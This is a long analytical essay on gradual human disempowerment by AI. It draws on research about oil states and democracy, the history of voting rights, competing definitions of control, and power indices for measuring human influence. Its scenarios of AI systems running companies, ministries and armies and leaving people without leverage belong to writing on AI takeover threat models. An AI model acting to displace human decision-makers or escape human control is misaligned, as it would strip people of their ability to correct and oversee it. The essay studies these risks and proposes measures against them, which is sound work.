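*Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (Ross, 2001) collects several explanations of how oil income might keep rulers in power. A government with oil can tax people lightly, and people who pay little tax may demand less say in how the government spends its money. Historians have traced the demand for representation in early modern England and France to kings' attempts to raise taxes. Oil money also pays for patronage, such as public jobs and subsidies, and lets a government crowd out or buy off independent businesses and associations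 that might otherwise organize against it. It can also pay for police and soldiers. In early 2011, as protests spread through the Arab world, the Saudi king announced about $130 billion in new spending, including housing, higher pay and 60,000 new security jobs.

The link between taxation and representation is the most disputed part. John Waterbury, a specialist on the Middle East, argued that heavy taxes there had caused revolts but never pressure for democracy. Saudi Arabia introduced a sales tax in 2018 and tripled it in 2020, and its citizens still have no elected parliament. *What Have We Learned about the Resource Curse?* (Ross 2015) describes a field experiment with 1,863 villagers in Indonesia that supports the link. Villagers monitored officials more closely after a treatment that involved taxation, but not after one that involved a windfall.

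### Ross's comparison of 113 countries

Ross's 2001 study was an early attempt to test the idea statistically beyond the Middle East. He used data on 113 countries from 1971 to 1997 and scored each country's democracy from 0 to 10. His model was roughly:

democracy = a + b₁ × oil + b₂ × minerals + b₃ × ln(income) + b₄ × Muslim share of population + b₅ × OECD membership + b₆ × democracy five years earlier + an effect for each year

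The oil variable is fuel exports as a percentage of the economy's output five years earlier, and the OECD is a group of mostly rich countries. The estimated b₁ was −0.035. Fuel exports were about 45 per cent of output in Angola, Nigeria and Kuwait, so the model implies that oil lowered each country's score by about 1.5 points out of 10.

The effect was larger in poor countries. In the model, a field that exports $10 billion of oil a year lowers the democracy score of a country of 20 million people by 0.93 points if income per head starts at $800, but by only 0.16 if it starts at $8,000. Exports of food and other farm products did not reduce democracy. This fits the idea that the effect depends on leverage, because farming employs many people and most of the money goes to private growers.

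Ross found less support for the particular channels through which oil might have its effect. Adding a measure of taxes to the model shrank the oil effect by 17 per cent, while measures of government spending and military spending shrank it by 7 and 6 per cent. These measures are crude, but most of the effect remained unexplained.

A bigger problem is that many of the countries that depend most on oil are monarchies on the Arabian Peninsula, which may be undemocratic for other reasons. When Ross controlled for that region, the effect of oil fell by about 60 per cent but remained statistically significant. He also reported in a footnote that the effect disappeared when he compared each country only with itself over time.

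### Two centuries of data

Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, followed countries from 1800 to 2006 to test whether resource income reduces democracy. Following each country over time can set aside differences in culture, geography and colonial past, which change slowly. Of the 53 countries they examined that relied on oil or other minerals, only eight showed the expected pattern, in which more resource income went with less democracy. Nineteen showed the opposite, and 26 showed no clear pattern. In a model of 163 countries, oil income went with slightly more democracy, if anything. They concluded that there was no resource curse.

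Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalysed Haber and Menaldo's data and objected that the original study had looked for oil's effect on democracy only in countries that had oil, without comparing them with countries that did not. Oil states became somewhat more democratic after the mid-1970s, but other countries democratised much more.

They also objected to treating 200 years as a single period. No country produced even $100 of oil per person before 1918, and only four did in 1949. Until the 1970s, a handful of Western companies also kept much of the profit from oil in poorer countries. Governments then seized the companies' assets or forced better terms on them, and their share of oil profits rose from 50 per cent in the early 1960s to 98 per cent by 1974. If oil protects rulers by giving them money, it should have begun to do so widely only after that. The yearly chance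 of a transition to democracy follows this pattern:

| Oil income per person | 1940–1980 | 1981–2002 |
|---|---|---|
| Under $100 | 1.67% | 3.70% |
| Over $100 | 1.74% | 1.56% |
| Over $500 | 1.90% | 0.74% |

A country with a 3.70 per cent annual chance of becoming democratic has about a 53 per cent chance of doing so within twenty years. At 1.56 per cent a year the chance is about 27 per cent, and at 0.74 per cent it is about 14 per cent. Oil states mostly missed the wave of democratization in the rest of the world, but only the largest producers became less likely to democratize than before.

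The result also holds in Haber and Menaldo's own model, which compares each country with itself, once the effect of oil is allowed to differ before and after about 1980. However, the size of the effect depends on the year chosen for the break. In one version, a large increase in oil income lowers a country's democracy score over five years by 1 point out of 100 if the break comes in 1980, and by 4.7 if it comes in 1984. Andersen and Ross estimate that oil explains about 4.5 per cent of the changes in democracy within authoritarian producers since 1984. They acknowledge that they cannot prove the seizure of oil profits caused the break, because they lack reliable data on it.

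There is good evidence that oil helps dictators survive. Ross's 2015 review describes an analysis that combined 29 studies and found that oil had a robust negative effect on democracy. From 1960 to 2008, no country with more oil and gas income per person than Mexico made a lasting transition to democracy. This evidence cannot show that oil is the main reason for any one dictatorship, and the evidence that oil undermines existing democracies is mixed.

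Latin America does not fit the pattern. *Is Russia Cursed by Oil?* cites the political scientist Thad Dunning's finding that dictatorships there were more likely to become democratic if they had oil. Dunning argues that in very unequal countries the rich fear that voters will take their property, and that oil eases this fear by giving the state another source of money. Democracy is thus affected by what the rich expect to lose as well as by a ruler's need for citizens' taxes.

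### Norway and the Gulf

When drillers found Norway's first large oil field in 1969, the country had had a constitution for more than 150 years and universal suffrage since 1913. Parliament set up a state oil company in 1972 and taxes oil profits at 78 per cent. The state puts its oil income into a fund, now worth about $2 trillion, and aims to spend only about 3 per cent of the fund a year. *Natural Resources: Curse or Blessing?* (van der Ploeg, 2011) names Norway and Botswana, which has diamonds, as resource-rich countries that have done well. In 2024 Botswana's voters removed the party that had governed since independence in 1966, and it gave up power peacefully.

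Norway shows that an established democracy can receive an enormous oil windfall without its citizens losing welfare or influence. But the state still depends on its citizens, because most of them have jobs, they pay high taxes, and the country's oil fund covers only about a quarter of the government's budget. Norway is therefore good evidence that institutions can control oil money, but much weaker evidence that they could survive if the state no longer depended on its people.

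The richest Gulf states give their citizens welfare but little political influence. Qatari citizens pay no income tax, receive free schooling and health care, and often work for the government. The emir appoints the cabinet, and political parties are illegal. Kuwait's elected parliament used to be the strongest in the Gulf, but the emir suspended it in 2024 for up to four years.

So welfare can outlast leverage if rulers have other reasons to provide it, such as fear of revolt, family ties or a wish to be admired. The Saudi government cut bonuses for public employees in 2016 and restored them seven months later, after widespread complaints. But such generosity is not guaranteed. Equatorial Guinea also depends on oil, and for years its income per person was among the highest in Africa, yet most of its people remained poor while the ruling family grew rich. People's influence seems to depend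 on their leverage more than their welfare does, at least where they had no strong institutions before the oil money arrived.

The Gulf states need workers, but most of those workers are foreigners. In Qatar, citizens make up only about an eighth of the population. Migrants build the roads and staff the hospitals, but they cannot vote, and those who lose their jobs usually have to leave unless another employer hires them. Although the states depend on migrants as a group, employers can easily replace any one of them, so the need for their work gives them little leverage.

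### Whether armies and factories won the vote

David Duvenaud, one of Kulveit's co-authors, applies the same reasoning to the history of democracy. In a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, he argued that Western states have treated people well for two or three centuries because they needed them, and because freedom and private property were the best recipe for growth. "Life can only get so bad when you're needed," he said. In his view, people never really steered their civilization, and this was tolerable because it depended on them. He calls Saudi Arabia perhaps the closest present-day comparison to a state that no longer needs its people, and says Norway has handled the same situation well.

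Duvenaud's historical example comes from Allan Dafoe. In Dafoe's account, Prussia began to educate its population in the eighteenth century because it needed ordinary men who could fight with muskets in large armies, although the elite did not want better-educated subjects. Duvenaud suggests that if competition between states pushed rulers to invest in ordinary people, it could also push them to stop.

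Military need explains Prussia's schools better than its voting rights. Prussia introduced compulsory schooling in 1763 and general conscription in 1814, but its voting system gave the rich far more weight until 1918. If military need led to equal voting there, it did so more than a century after conscription began.

Other countries provide better evidence. Sweden introduced conscription in 1901, campaigners demanded "one man, one vote, one rifle", and nearly all men gained the vote in 1909. In 1918, after millions of men had fought in the First World War, Britain abolished the property test that had kept about two in five men from voting. Strikes also helped extend the vote. Belgium's parliament gave all adult men a vote during a general strike in 1893, though richer and better-educated men received extra votes. Finland had no army of its own when a general strike in 1905 led to equal voting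 rights for men and women in 1906.

Wider studies support part of this account. In 2009, Adam Przeworski examined the extension of voting rights around the world and concluded that the poor mostly won the vote by fighting for it, while parties later gave it to women to win their support. Toke Aidt and Peter Jensen found in 2014 that European governments were more likely to widen the vote after revolutions in neighbouring countries. Both findings suggest that rulers gave way to people who could threaten them, but neither shows that the threat came from soldiers or factory workers in particular.

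There are also clear counterexamples. Most white men in the United States could vote by the 1840s, when the country had a tiny army and few factories. The Soviet Union had millions of soldiers and industrial workers but no free elections. Swiss women worked throughout the country's industrialization but could not vote in national elections until 1971. Alessandro Lizzeri and Nicola Persico argued in 2004 that Britain's elite widened the vote partly for its own benefit, because politicians who had to please more voters would spend money on sewers and clean water instead of favours.

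Being needed therefore helped organized people win the vote, but it was neither necessary nor sufficient. It is even less certain that people lose the vote once they are no longer needed. Britain stopped conscripting men in 1960, the United States in 1973 and France by 2001, and none of them took away men's right to vote. But these governments still needed men as workers and taxpayers, so the end of conscription tests only part of Duvenaud's argument.

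### Where the comparison with AI is weak

Oil states still depend on people. The Shah of Iran had spent heavily on his army, but in the autumn of 1978 oil workers went on strike and cut off most of the country's exports. The following February the army's commanders declared themselves neutral, and his government fell. Duvenaud points out that anyone attempting a coup today has to persuade many soldiers to go along. A ruler whose machines pumped the oil, ran the ministries and guarded the palace would not need such cooperation. An oil state also needs foreign buyers, whose own economies run on human work. In these respects, a state that depended on AI could need its people far less than any oil state does.

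In other respects AI may be less dangerous than the comparison suggests. Oil money mostly reached governments that were already undemocratic, while advanced AI is arriving first in rich democracies, where the evidence that windfalls do harm is weakest. Governments would also have to collect the money from AI companies, which may resist. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026) applies the rentier comparison to AI and proposes that governments tax the use of AI models before they lose the incentive to do so. It wrongly claims that most Saudis and Omanis live in abject poverty, which obscures the evidence from the Gulf that people can lose influence and still live comfortably.

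Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Duvenaud, doubted that a country like Britain would abandon democracy just because machines did the work. He thought people would still value elections and have the wealth to defend them. Duvenaud replied that support for democracy would erode gradually. People living on state payments would have more time and more reason to protest, and governments would be tempted to restrict them. He gave the example of the Canadian truck drivers who blocked the centre of Ottawa in 2022 to protest against vaccine rules, and said that in future nobody would have a big truck.

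### How much control people have in oil states

Governments of oil states have considerable control over their countries' direction. Norway's parliament decided how fast to spend the country's oil wealth, and Norwegians can vote for parties that want to spend more or less. Saudi Arabia's crown prince has set national goals for 2030, which ordinary Saudis did not choose.

Gulf governments respond to what citizens want mainly when rulers fear unrest, as they did with the 2011 spending and the restored bonuses. They respond much less to demands for political rights. Norwegian governments also respond to elections, and their fear of losing office has some of the same effect as the fear of revolt in the Gulf.

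Norwegians can correct mistakes by replacing the government. Kuwaitis could question ministers and force some out through parliament until the emir suspended it. Saudis can complain, sometimes successfully, but they cannot remove the ruler who decides.

These cases differ most clearly in the leverage people had over the state. Kuwait's pearl merchants did not govern, but they had leverage until the ruler no longer needed their taxes. Oil workers in Iran still had it in 1978 because the state could not pump oil without them. Norwegians have kept theirs through their taxes and work as well as their votes, so nobody yet knows whether votes alone would be enough.

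## What baseline the warning assumes

Kuwait's merchants had never governed Kuwait, but they still lost something real. Whether that counts as a loss of control depends on what control means, and people who warn about AI do not all use the word in the same way.

### What the 2025 paper takes for granted

Kulveit and colleagues never state their baseline in one place. Their summary mentions a gradual loss of control "of our own civilization", which suggests that people once had such control. That wording is open to Lee's objection, but their argument relies on a weaker assumption.

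The warning assumes that societal systems respond to what people want. In the economy, it puts more weight on ordinary buying and working than on boycotts and strikes, which people use to push the economy in a chosen direction. It acknowledges that culture is harder to judge, since culture shapes people's wishes as well as reflecting them, but says that schools and public criticism let people guide it to some extent.

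The warning also assumes that people have leverage over the state. Even a totalitarian state needs people to staff its security forces, and those people can refuse an order or let someone else overthrow the government. Democracies depend on most citizens paying their taxes and obeying the law without being constantly forced to.

Finally, the warning assumes that conditions cannot stay below some minimum for long. The authors acknowledge that states have seized property, revoked rights and committed genocide. But they argue that all these states still relied on people, which left people some influence, and that the states eventually collapsed if they failed to meet basic needs. They describe a similar "guardrail" in culture, where customs that badly harmed a community tended to disappear as that community lost out to others. Hanson thinks this selection among cultures has stopped working.

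A country could have responsive markets, a government that fears its soldiers and a minimum standard of living without anybody setting a goal for the country as a whole. The paper mentions steering humanity's course only as something that better forecasting and bargaining tools might make possible. Its argument therefore doesn't need the objection's second premise, that a group controls its future only if somebody sets its goals and achieves them.

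### How solid the floor is

The claim about collapse is too strong. The Soviet famine of 1932–33 killed millions of people, and the Soviet state lasted until 1991. The famine that followed China's Great Leap Forward killed tens of millions, and the Communist Party still governs. Both governments took grain from the villages to feed the cities and to export, so the people who starved in the largest numbers were not those the governments depended on most directly.

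Rulers also have little reason to protect people they can replace. Many sugar planters in the eighteenth-century Caribbean found it cheaper to buy new captives from Africa than to keep enslaved workers alive long enough to raise children. Enslaved people in Saint-Domingue, now Haiti, rebelled in 1791 and ended slavery there, but on many other islands it lasted for decades more. A more defensible claim is that no ruler has yet been able to do without most of the population. This dependence protects the population as a whole much better than it protects any particular group within it.

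The baseline also depends on the historical period used for comparison. Wiblin, introducing his interview with Duvenaud, writes that for most of history ordinary people had almost no control over their governments, and that liberal democracy is recent. Someone who compares the future with today's democracies will see the end of free elections as an enormous loss, while someone who compares it with the last five thousand years may see a return to normal. But ordinary people had some leverage long before they could vote, because even the pharaohs needed farmers. Rulers who no longer needed most people would be new by either standard.

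### Whether the authors set it too high or too low

*preconditions of gradual disempowerment* argues that the baseline is too high. Its author notes that the paper calls today's systems "fairly aligned" while its footnote claims only some degree of alignment, and asks how much would be enough. As evidence that people's ability to notice and correct mistakes was already declining, the essay reports that the share of American adults in the lowest literacy band rose from 19 per cent in 2017 to 28 per cent in 2023, though the author accepts that literacy is only an indirect sign of that ability. People have something to lose whether alignment is "fair" or only partial, but the amount differs.

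The philosopher Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, makes nearly the opposite complaint, that the gradual scenarios contain only feedback that makes things worse and that their societies slide towards catastrophe without serious opposition. In his view, people interpret what is happening to them, organize and fight back, perhaps before the most powerful AI arrives. He borrows from Alex Roland's history of military technology the idea that an invention opens a door and people decide whether to go through it. Dafoe uses the same image to argue that competition pushes people through it.

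The criticism is only partly fair, because Kulveit and his co-authors discuss strikes, protests and revolutions. They count these as part of people's present leverage and expect AI to weaken them. The remaining dispute is whether people would use this leverage while they still had it. Jedlička offers historical parallels but no estimate of how likely they would be to do so.

### Control as setting and reaching goals

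Chin and colleagues complain that people warn about losing control without saying what control is. They define it as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals "that are not a foregone conclusion", and to achieve them reliably. By this definition, nobody controls the sunrise, which happens whatever people do, or a fair lottery, where a win is luck. Whoever sets the goal can also be part of the means of reaching it, as a teacher is in a classroom.

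Control in this sense has four requirements:

- **Setting and changing goals.** A tourist who meets a traffic jam on the way to the airport can change the route, the flight or the whole trip. One who refuses to leave the original route may lose the holiday.
- **A working control loop.** Someone has to sense what is happening, decide what to do and act on it, over and over. A political party that relies on a poll taken before a scandal will campaign in the wrong places.
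- **Requisite variety.** The term comes from the cybernetician Ross Ashby and means enough capacity to deal with whatever the surroundings do. A heater that copes with an ordinary winter but not with a blizzard lacks it, and so does a powerful heater whose thermostat checks the room once a year.
- **Aligned goals.** The parts have to serve the whole where their work meets. A delivery company needs drivers who want to arrive on time, but it doesn't matter whether they care about its profits.

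The paper represents control of a goal as a function f(g, s), which gives "yes" if system s has a good chance of achieving goal g. People control a goal if the function gives "yes" for at least one system available to them. The same people can therefore control one goal and not another. For example, governments had a system that could repair the ozone layer, which the paper cites as a control loop for all humanity, but so far they have none that keeps warming below 1.5°C.

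The requirements can also conflict, because rules that coordinate the parts limit what each part can do. Coffee quotas stopped exporters from flooding the market, but they also stopped Costa Rica from selling more mild coffee to member countries when drinkers wanted it.

This is a lower standard than the objectors use. A shepherd with a dog controls a flock without controlling each sheep. Two social theorists, Watson and Brezovec, hold that outsiders can disturb a social system but never control it. The paper replies that someone who reliably gets what they want by disturbing a system has imperfect but meaningful control over it. Lee's nudges to the supertanker would count as control if they worked reliably.

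### Whether humanity has been in the driver's seat

Chin and colleagues believe that humanity has largely been in control of its future, even though it has no central authority. They also say that a parliament that cannot pass any bill has lost the ability to set goals. Humanity has never had a parliament, so either it sets goals in some other way or their claim about control is wrong.

They do propose another way to identify a group's goals, which is to infer them from what the group does, even if nobody has stated them. Mathematicians never voted to look for mathematical truths, but their field plainly pursues them. The inference works for mathematics because its members agree on what a proof is and try something else when an approach fails. It is riskier for humanity. The same method could lead us to say that a river has the goal of reaching the sea. If we infer humanity's goals from whatever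 happens, then every outcome fits those goals, and no future could count as a loss of control.

To avoid this circle, we have to use another source, such as votes or surveys, to find out what people want, and then see whether they try another approach when something blocks them. Humanity passes that test for some goals. People everywhere want enough to eat, and after bad harvests they have bred better crops, built up reserves and shipped grain. Famine kills a much smaller share of the world's people than it did a century ago. Humanity does worse on climate, where most people say they want their governments to do more.

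The paper's historical evidence partly supports the other side. The paper suggests that religious bans on pork and beef suited the societies that adopted them, because pigs were hard to rear in the Near East and cattle in India were worth more for milk and work than for meat. If so, the bans could have spread because communities that kept them did better, even if nobody understood why, a process Hanson would call cultural evolution.

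The phrase "the driver's seat" may make a weaker claim, that only humans, and not machines, have made the decisions so far. This reading fits the rest of the passage, which discusses people who would welcome AI as humanity's successor and an attempt to found a religion that worshipped an AI. Lee could accept the weaker claim, since humans can make all the decisions without controlling the outcome.

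The authors also argue that people can lose control without anyone else gaining it, for example if AI disrupts an institution and nobody then runs it. They regard small losses as normal, since people miss trains and governments lose elections, and care about whether the people affected can recover. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* also includes recovery in its definition of disempowerment, but there the loss is of influence over civilization's long-term course. The objection is strongest against that definition, because Hanson doubts that anyone has ever had much influence of that kind.

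### What would happen if everyone wanted it

Readers of an online forum discussed a simpler definition of control. One complained that disempowerment implies losing a control that nobody has properly defined. In an extreme version of the definition, humanity has control if whatever it unanimously chooses happens. A weaker version requires only that whatever a majority of a country's citizens chooses happens. The reader thought that people already fail the weaker test, because a liberal democracy's legal protections could block a majority that wanted a company to switch off a data centre and stop running an AI model. Even a supermajority could not be sure of succeeding, and certainly not quickly.

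Another reader replied that a supermajority usually can do this if it cares enough. Members of the US Congress would have reason to vote as most of their voters wanted, the president would probably agree, and a law can close a data centre. A supermajority could fail if it left out the powerful, but the second reader took this as a sign that people share power unequally, not that humans as a whole lack it. The first reader answered that most people have lost control either way.

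Gilens and Page found that when four in five Americans wanted a policy change, it happened within four years less than half the time. But polls count people who hardly care alongside people who would change their vote over the issue, so this finding is weak evidence of what a determined supermajority could achieve. The American government can stop a company from running a model, as the Commerce Department did within days in June 2026. The department acted without a vote, so the case doesn't show whether a majority could make the government act.

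People may also have chosen a government that responds slowly to majorities. Constitutions protect owners and minorities from sudden shifts in public opinion, and voters can amend most of them. A country that let a bare majority close any business overnight would do better on this test, but many of its citizens might want to leave.

The unanimity test is easier to pass than it looks. People have held every position of power until now, so if all of them had wanted the same thing and acted on it, nobody could have stopped them. Even the spread of farming passes, because farming could not have spread if every band had refused it. The test is still useful because it could detect a change that the warning predicts, in which machines run the companies, ministries and armies and no longer take orders. People could then fail to get something even if all eight billion of them agreed on it.

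People don't always act on what they want, though. Every couple in a country might want a larger next generation, and each might still have one child. *Deliberative Technology for Alignment (2023)* defines the "will of humanity" as the futures that people want enough to act on voluntarily, to exclude idle wishes. This definition needs no central body, but an observer who looked only at what the couples did could mistake the shrinking population for what they wanted.

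### Riding a horse

The objection is persuasive partly because it relies on an idea of control that nobody would want. An online essay about what it would mean to take over the world starts with the easier question of how to take over a horse. If riders had to direct every muscle, the horse would fall over. Being able to control more things helps only someone who has enough information, and can think fast enough, to control them well. A good rider decides where the horse goes and leaves the breathing, balancing and footing to the horse.

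On this view, people control a system if it runs by itself, they can adjust part of it, and the rest adapts to the change. Much of an economy works like this. When the German government taxes coffee, shops, traders and drinkers adjust without further orders. But South Korea's government has been trying to raise the birth rate for twenty years, and the rate fell for most of that time.

One reader objected that this definition comes close to saying that people control whatever they can control. The objection is partly fair, since the essay doesn't say how much people must be able to adjust. The essay's point about new kinds of control is more useful. Suppose the horse learns to ride a bicycle. The rider's control grows if the horse lets the rider direct that too. Otherwise, the rider has a smaller share of the control than before, even though the rider can still direct everything they could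 before.

People could likewise keep every power they have today and still end up with a small share of the total, if AI systems or a few people who own them get the new powers. Kulveit and colleagues use the term "relative disempowerment" for a milder version, in which people grow richer while directing less and less of the economy. They compare it to the position of many Indigenous peoples in North America, who now make more elaborate traditional art and reach wider audiences than before, but have little influence in the states around them. The objection does not apply to this kind of loss, which concerns who will hold powers that do not exist yet.

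### Whether humanity can be an agent

A rider is one person with one destination, while humanity has billions of people who disagree. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit argued in *Group Agency* (2011) that a group can be an agent in its own right if it forms views and aims and acts on them consistently. Counting votes doesn't guarantee this. Suppose that three governments are considering a treaty on a chemical, and each will sign only if it thinks both that the chemical does harm and that the treaty would work:

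| Government | Is the chemical harmful? | Would the treaty work? | Sign? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| B | Yes | No | No |
| C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Most members of a group can accept each reason for signing an agreement while most also oppose signing it. List and Pettit proved in 2002 that no voting rule can always avoid such contradictions if it accepts every consistent set of opinions and treats all voters, and all questions, alike. A group can treat the questions differently by voting only on the reasons and letting the decision follow from them, but it will then sometimes do what most of its members oppose. To act as one agent, a group therefore needs a procedure for reaching consistent decisions, and its members have to accept some results they oppose.

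Humanity has no general procedure of this kind, only a few for particular subjects, such as the binding votes under the Montreal Protocol. Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher who urges people to adopt "the perspective of humanity", concedes in a 2020 article for the World Economic Forum that humanity "is not a coherent agent". He recommends the perspective as an ethical lens that takes in the roughly hundred billion people who came before us and everyone yet to be born. Someone can ask what would be wise for humanity, just as they can ask what would be good for a family that never discusses anything.

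In a 2019 talk, Ord warned that humanity had gained the power to destroy itself but not yet the wisdom to avoid doing so. Humanity doesn't have to act as a single agent for that power to be used, since the leaders of two nuclear-armed states could use it without asking anyone else. So some people can have enormous power over humanity's future while humanity as a group has very little.

The objectors are therefore right that a group without a decision procedure cannot steer, but people can influence events without forming a group agent. Shoppers change what shops stock without meeting one another, and conscripts can desert one at a time. Proving that humanity is not an agent would not disprove the responsiveness, leverage or floor that the 2025 paper assumes.

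AI might help supply the missing procedures. *A Survey of the Potential Long-term Impacts of AI (2022)* suggests that AI systems that are better than people at making credible commitments could help people avoid arms races and other destructive competition. It also warns that a future people control is not necessarily better than one competition produces, because the outcome depends on whose values prevail. China's one-child policy was an attempt at collective control, and many families suffered because of it.

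### The definitions applied to the seven cases

The table applies four of these ideas to the seven cases. It leaves out the unanimity test, which all seven would pass if everyone acted on the shared wish. Its second column uses the strictest form of Chin and colleagues' definition, in which somebody sets a goal for the whole.

| Case | Did someone set a goal for the whole and reach it? | Would the outcome have differed if a majority had wanted something else? | Could people adjust it as it went along? | Did the powerful need the people affected? |
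|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farming | No | No, in the long run | Only early on, and locally | No, farmers needed land |
| Birth rates | No, though China's government tried | Yes for family size, hardly for the total | Slowly | Yes, as future workers |
| Coffee | Partly, from 1963 to 1989 | Yes, if the majority had money | Yes for what people drink, less for what growers earn | Drinkers yes, any one group of growers hardly |
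| US policy | Yes, governments did | Sometimes | Yes, but slowly | Yes |
| Ozone | Yes | Probably, in the main producing countries | Yes | Governments needed one another |
| Cloning, nuclear power and AI | Yes for cloning bans and French reactors, no for AI | Yes for cloning, little so far for AI | Partly | Less for AI than for the others |
| Oil states | Yes, rulers or parliaments did | Yes in Norway, seldom in the Gulf | Yes in Norway, little in the Gulf | Yes in Norway, little in the Gulf |

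Whether the objection succeeds depends on which people and which kind of control we mean:

| Case | Does the objection succeed? | What people could still lose |
|---|---|---|
| Farming | Yes, for humanity as a whole | A community's control over its own way of life |
| Birth rates | Yes for the total, no for families | Governments' help in having the children they want |
| Coffee | Yes, since 1989 | Influence over production, if they lose their wages |
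| US policy | No | Most citizens' influence, or benefits they get by coincidence |
| Ozone | No | The ability to make and enforce agreements |
| Cloning, nuclear power and AI | No for cloning and nuclear power, mostly yes for AI | The chance to refuse or delay a technology |
| Oil states | No for rulers, mostly yes for Gulf citizens | Leverage over a government they never ran |

The objection defeats one version of the warning, in which humanity as a whole loses control over the course of civilization. Humanity had no such control in the farming, birth-rate and coffee cases, except in the years when governments managed the coffee trade. But some version of the warning still applies in all seven cases, because the people involved had something else to lose. The American case comes closest to being an exception if Gilens and Page are right that average citizens have no independent influence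 on policy. Even then, the government depends on their taxes and work.

An objector can answer that growers who lose bargaining power have a real complaint, but that this is very different from humanity losing its future. The objector is right to ask for more argument. Kulveit and his co-authors call the end point an existential catastrophe, and a loss of leverage alone wouldn't justify the phrase. They would have to show that the floor would fail too, or that people would permanently lose the chance of a much better future.

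The clearest example of what can happen to people without leverage is the foragers, whose descendants ended up as a small part of the population in much of Europe. Saudi citizens also have little leverage, but their rulers still share a country, a religion and often a family with them.

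## How human influence could be measured

Nobody publishes a figure for how much influence people have over their societies, as governments do for births, prices and unemployment. Moon and Boudreaux (2026), in *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, a report for the research organization RAND, note that no metric for the loss of human decision-making is widely accepted. The current level of influence matters as well as the trend. *preconditions of gradual disempowerment* argues that if Kulveit and colleagues have misjudged how well today's systems serve people, everything that follows from that judgment needs to be reconsidered, including policies based on it.

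Some possible measures of human influence come from the mathematics of voting and communication, and others from existing economic statistics. The mathematical measures define influence more clearly, but the statistics are much easier to collect.

### Counting swings

The Banzhaf index is a way to put a number on leverage. Its name comes from John Banzhaf, an American lawyer who argued in 1965 that the number of votes a member holds is a poor guide to the member's power. Suppose that several blocs hold different numbers of votes, and that a group of them gets its way if its votes reach a quota. A bloc is critical to a winning coalition if the coalition would fall below the quota without it. Each such case is a swing, and a bloc's index is its share of all the swings:

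index = the bloc's swings ÷ all blocs' swings

As an invented example, give workers 5 votes, owners 3 and the state 2, with a quota of 6. The votes stand for whatever a bloc can withhold, such as labour, money or legal permission. Three coalitions can win:

| Winning coalition | Votes | Critical members |
|---|---|---|
| Workers and owners | 8 | Workers, owners |
| Workers and state | 7 | Workers, state |
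| All three | 10 | Workers |

Workers have three of the five swings, or 60 per cent. Owners and the state have 20 per cent each, although owners have more votes than the state.

Now suppose that AI-run firms do most of the work and hold 4 votes, which leaves workers with 1. Workers then have only one of the twelve swings, in the coalition with owners and the state that reaches exactly 6 votes, so their index is about 8 per cent. No bloc can win alone in either society, so none controls the whole, but workers have lost most of their influence.

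The last column of this table gives the chance that workers would be critical if each of the other blocs tossed a coin to decide whether to join.

| Workers' votes | AI-run firms' votes | Workers' share of swings | Chance that workers are critical |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 60% | 75% |
| 4 | 1 | 42% | 62.5% |
| 3 | 2 | 33% | 50% |
| 2 | 3 | 17% | 25% |
| 1 | 4 | 8% | 12.5% |

The last column uses the formula by which *InfluenceNet* (2025) defines the Banzhaf index. Scores of this kind do not add up to a fixed total, as *Dimensions of Power* (2026) explains, so people often convert them into shares. Which step hurts workers most depends on the version used. Their share falls most when they lose their first vote, but their chance of being critical falls most when they go from three votes to two. Losing the first vote also ends their veto, because the other blocs can then reach 6 without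 them. In this model, workers therefore lose the protection of being indispensable while they are still the largest bloc.

The Shapley–Shubik index, a closely related measure, is the share of all possible orders of joining a coalition in which a given bloc's arrival makes the coalition win. It gives workers 67 per cent in the society without AI-run firms and 8 per cent in the one where those firms have 4 votes, so the choice between the two indices matters little here.

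The bigger difficulty is that nobody knows how many votes workers have in a real society, or what the quota is. Counting swings also assumes that all coalitions are equally likely. *Cohesion-Sensitive Power Indices* (2026) argues that real coalitions often face severe internal friction, and describes an index for the German parliament that gives less weight to coalitions of parties whose positions are far apart. Workers with a single vote can make a difference only if owners and the state both side with them against the AI-run firms. If the owners also own those firms, even 8 per cent overstates the workers' influence.

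### Decisions that no longer need a person

Moon and Boudreaux apply similar reasoning to particular decisions, where the rules are often written down. They propose tracking which coalitions are decisive, how small a decisive coalition can be, and how many of its members are human.

Suppose three officials handle visa applications and any two can approve one. If an AI system replaces one official, every pair still includes a person. If AI systems replace two, those systems can approve a visa together and the remaining official cannot stop them. A rule that every group able to make a decision must include a person would allow one replacement but not two. Moon and Boudreaux recommend that policymakers consider such minimum requirements for government, the armed forces and essential infrastructure.

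The model also has an end point, at which a single smallest coalition decides everything. A rule of unanimity would fit that description too, since the only coalition that can then decide is everybody. So an observer has to look at who belongs to the coalition as well as how many coalitions there are.

AI can also weaken people's influence without having a vote, by shaping which options they see. Boudreaux calls this agenda control in RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026). If three officials vote on visa applications but software drops nine in ten before any official reads them, the officials still hold all the votes, so a count of coalitions would show no change.

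### Empowerment in information theory

Coalitions suit decisions that people make by joining forces. In 2005 Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv proposed a measure for a single agent, a person or a robot, and called it empowerment. They treated the agent's actions as signals and the later state of the world as the message that arrives. Empowerment is the greatest amount of information the agent could send in this way:

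empowerment = max I(A; S′)

Here A is the action and S′ is the state that follows. I is their mutual information, which measures, in bits, how much an observer could learn about the action from the state. The maximum is over every way of choosing among the actions.

Suppose a person has eight buttons that each open a different door. The person can bring about eight distinguishable outcomes, so their empowerment is log₂ 8 = 3 bits. If the eight buttons open only four doors, two buttons to each, empowerment falls to 2 bits. If doors open at random whatever the person presses, it is zero. Unreliable buttons fall in between. Two buttons that each open the right door 90 per cent of the time and the wrong one otherwise give about 0.53 bits, compared with 1 bit if they always worked.

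This definition doesn't require a plan or any knowledge of what people want, which makes it useful for determining whether they have any influence at all. An electorate that chooses between two parties has at most one bit of influence at each election, and none if the parties would govern identically.

But the formula counts outcomes regardless of how much they matter, so a choice among a thousand shades of wallpaper scores about 10 bits and a choice between war and peace scores 1. It also counts what an agent could do with perfect knowledge, even if the agent lacks that knowledge. *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment*, an online post, describes a hypothetical AI that hands someone a remote control for the universe without saying what the buttons do. The formula would give that person an enormous score even though they would be almost helpless.

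### Counting the goals a person could reach

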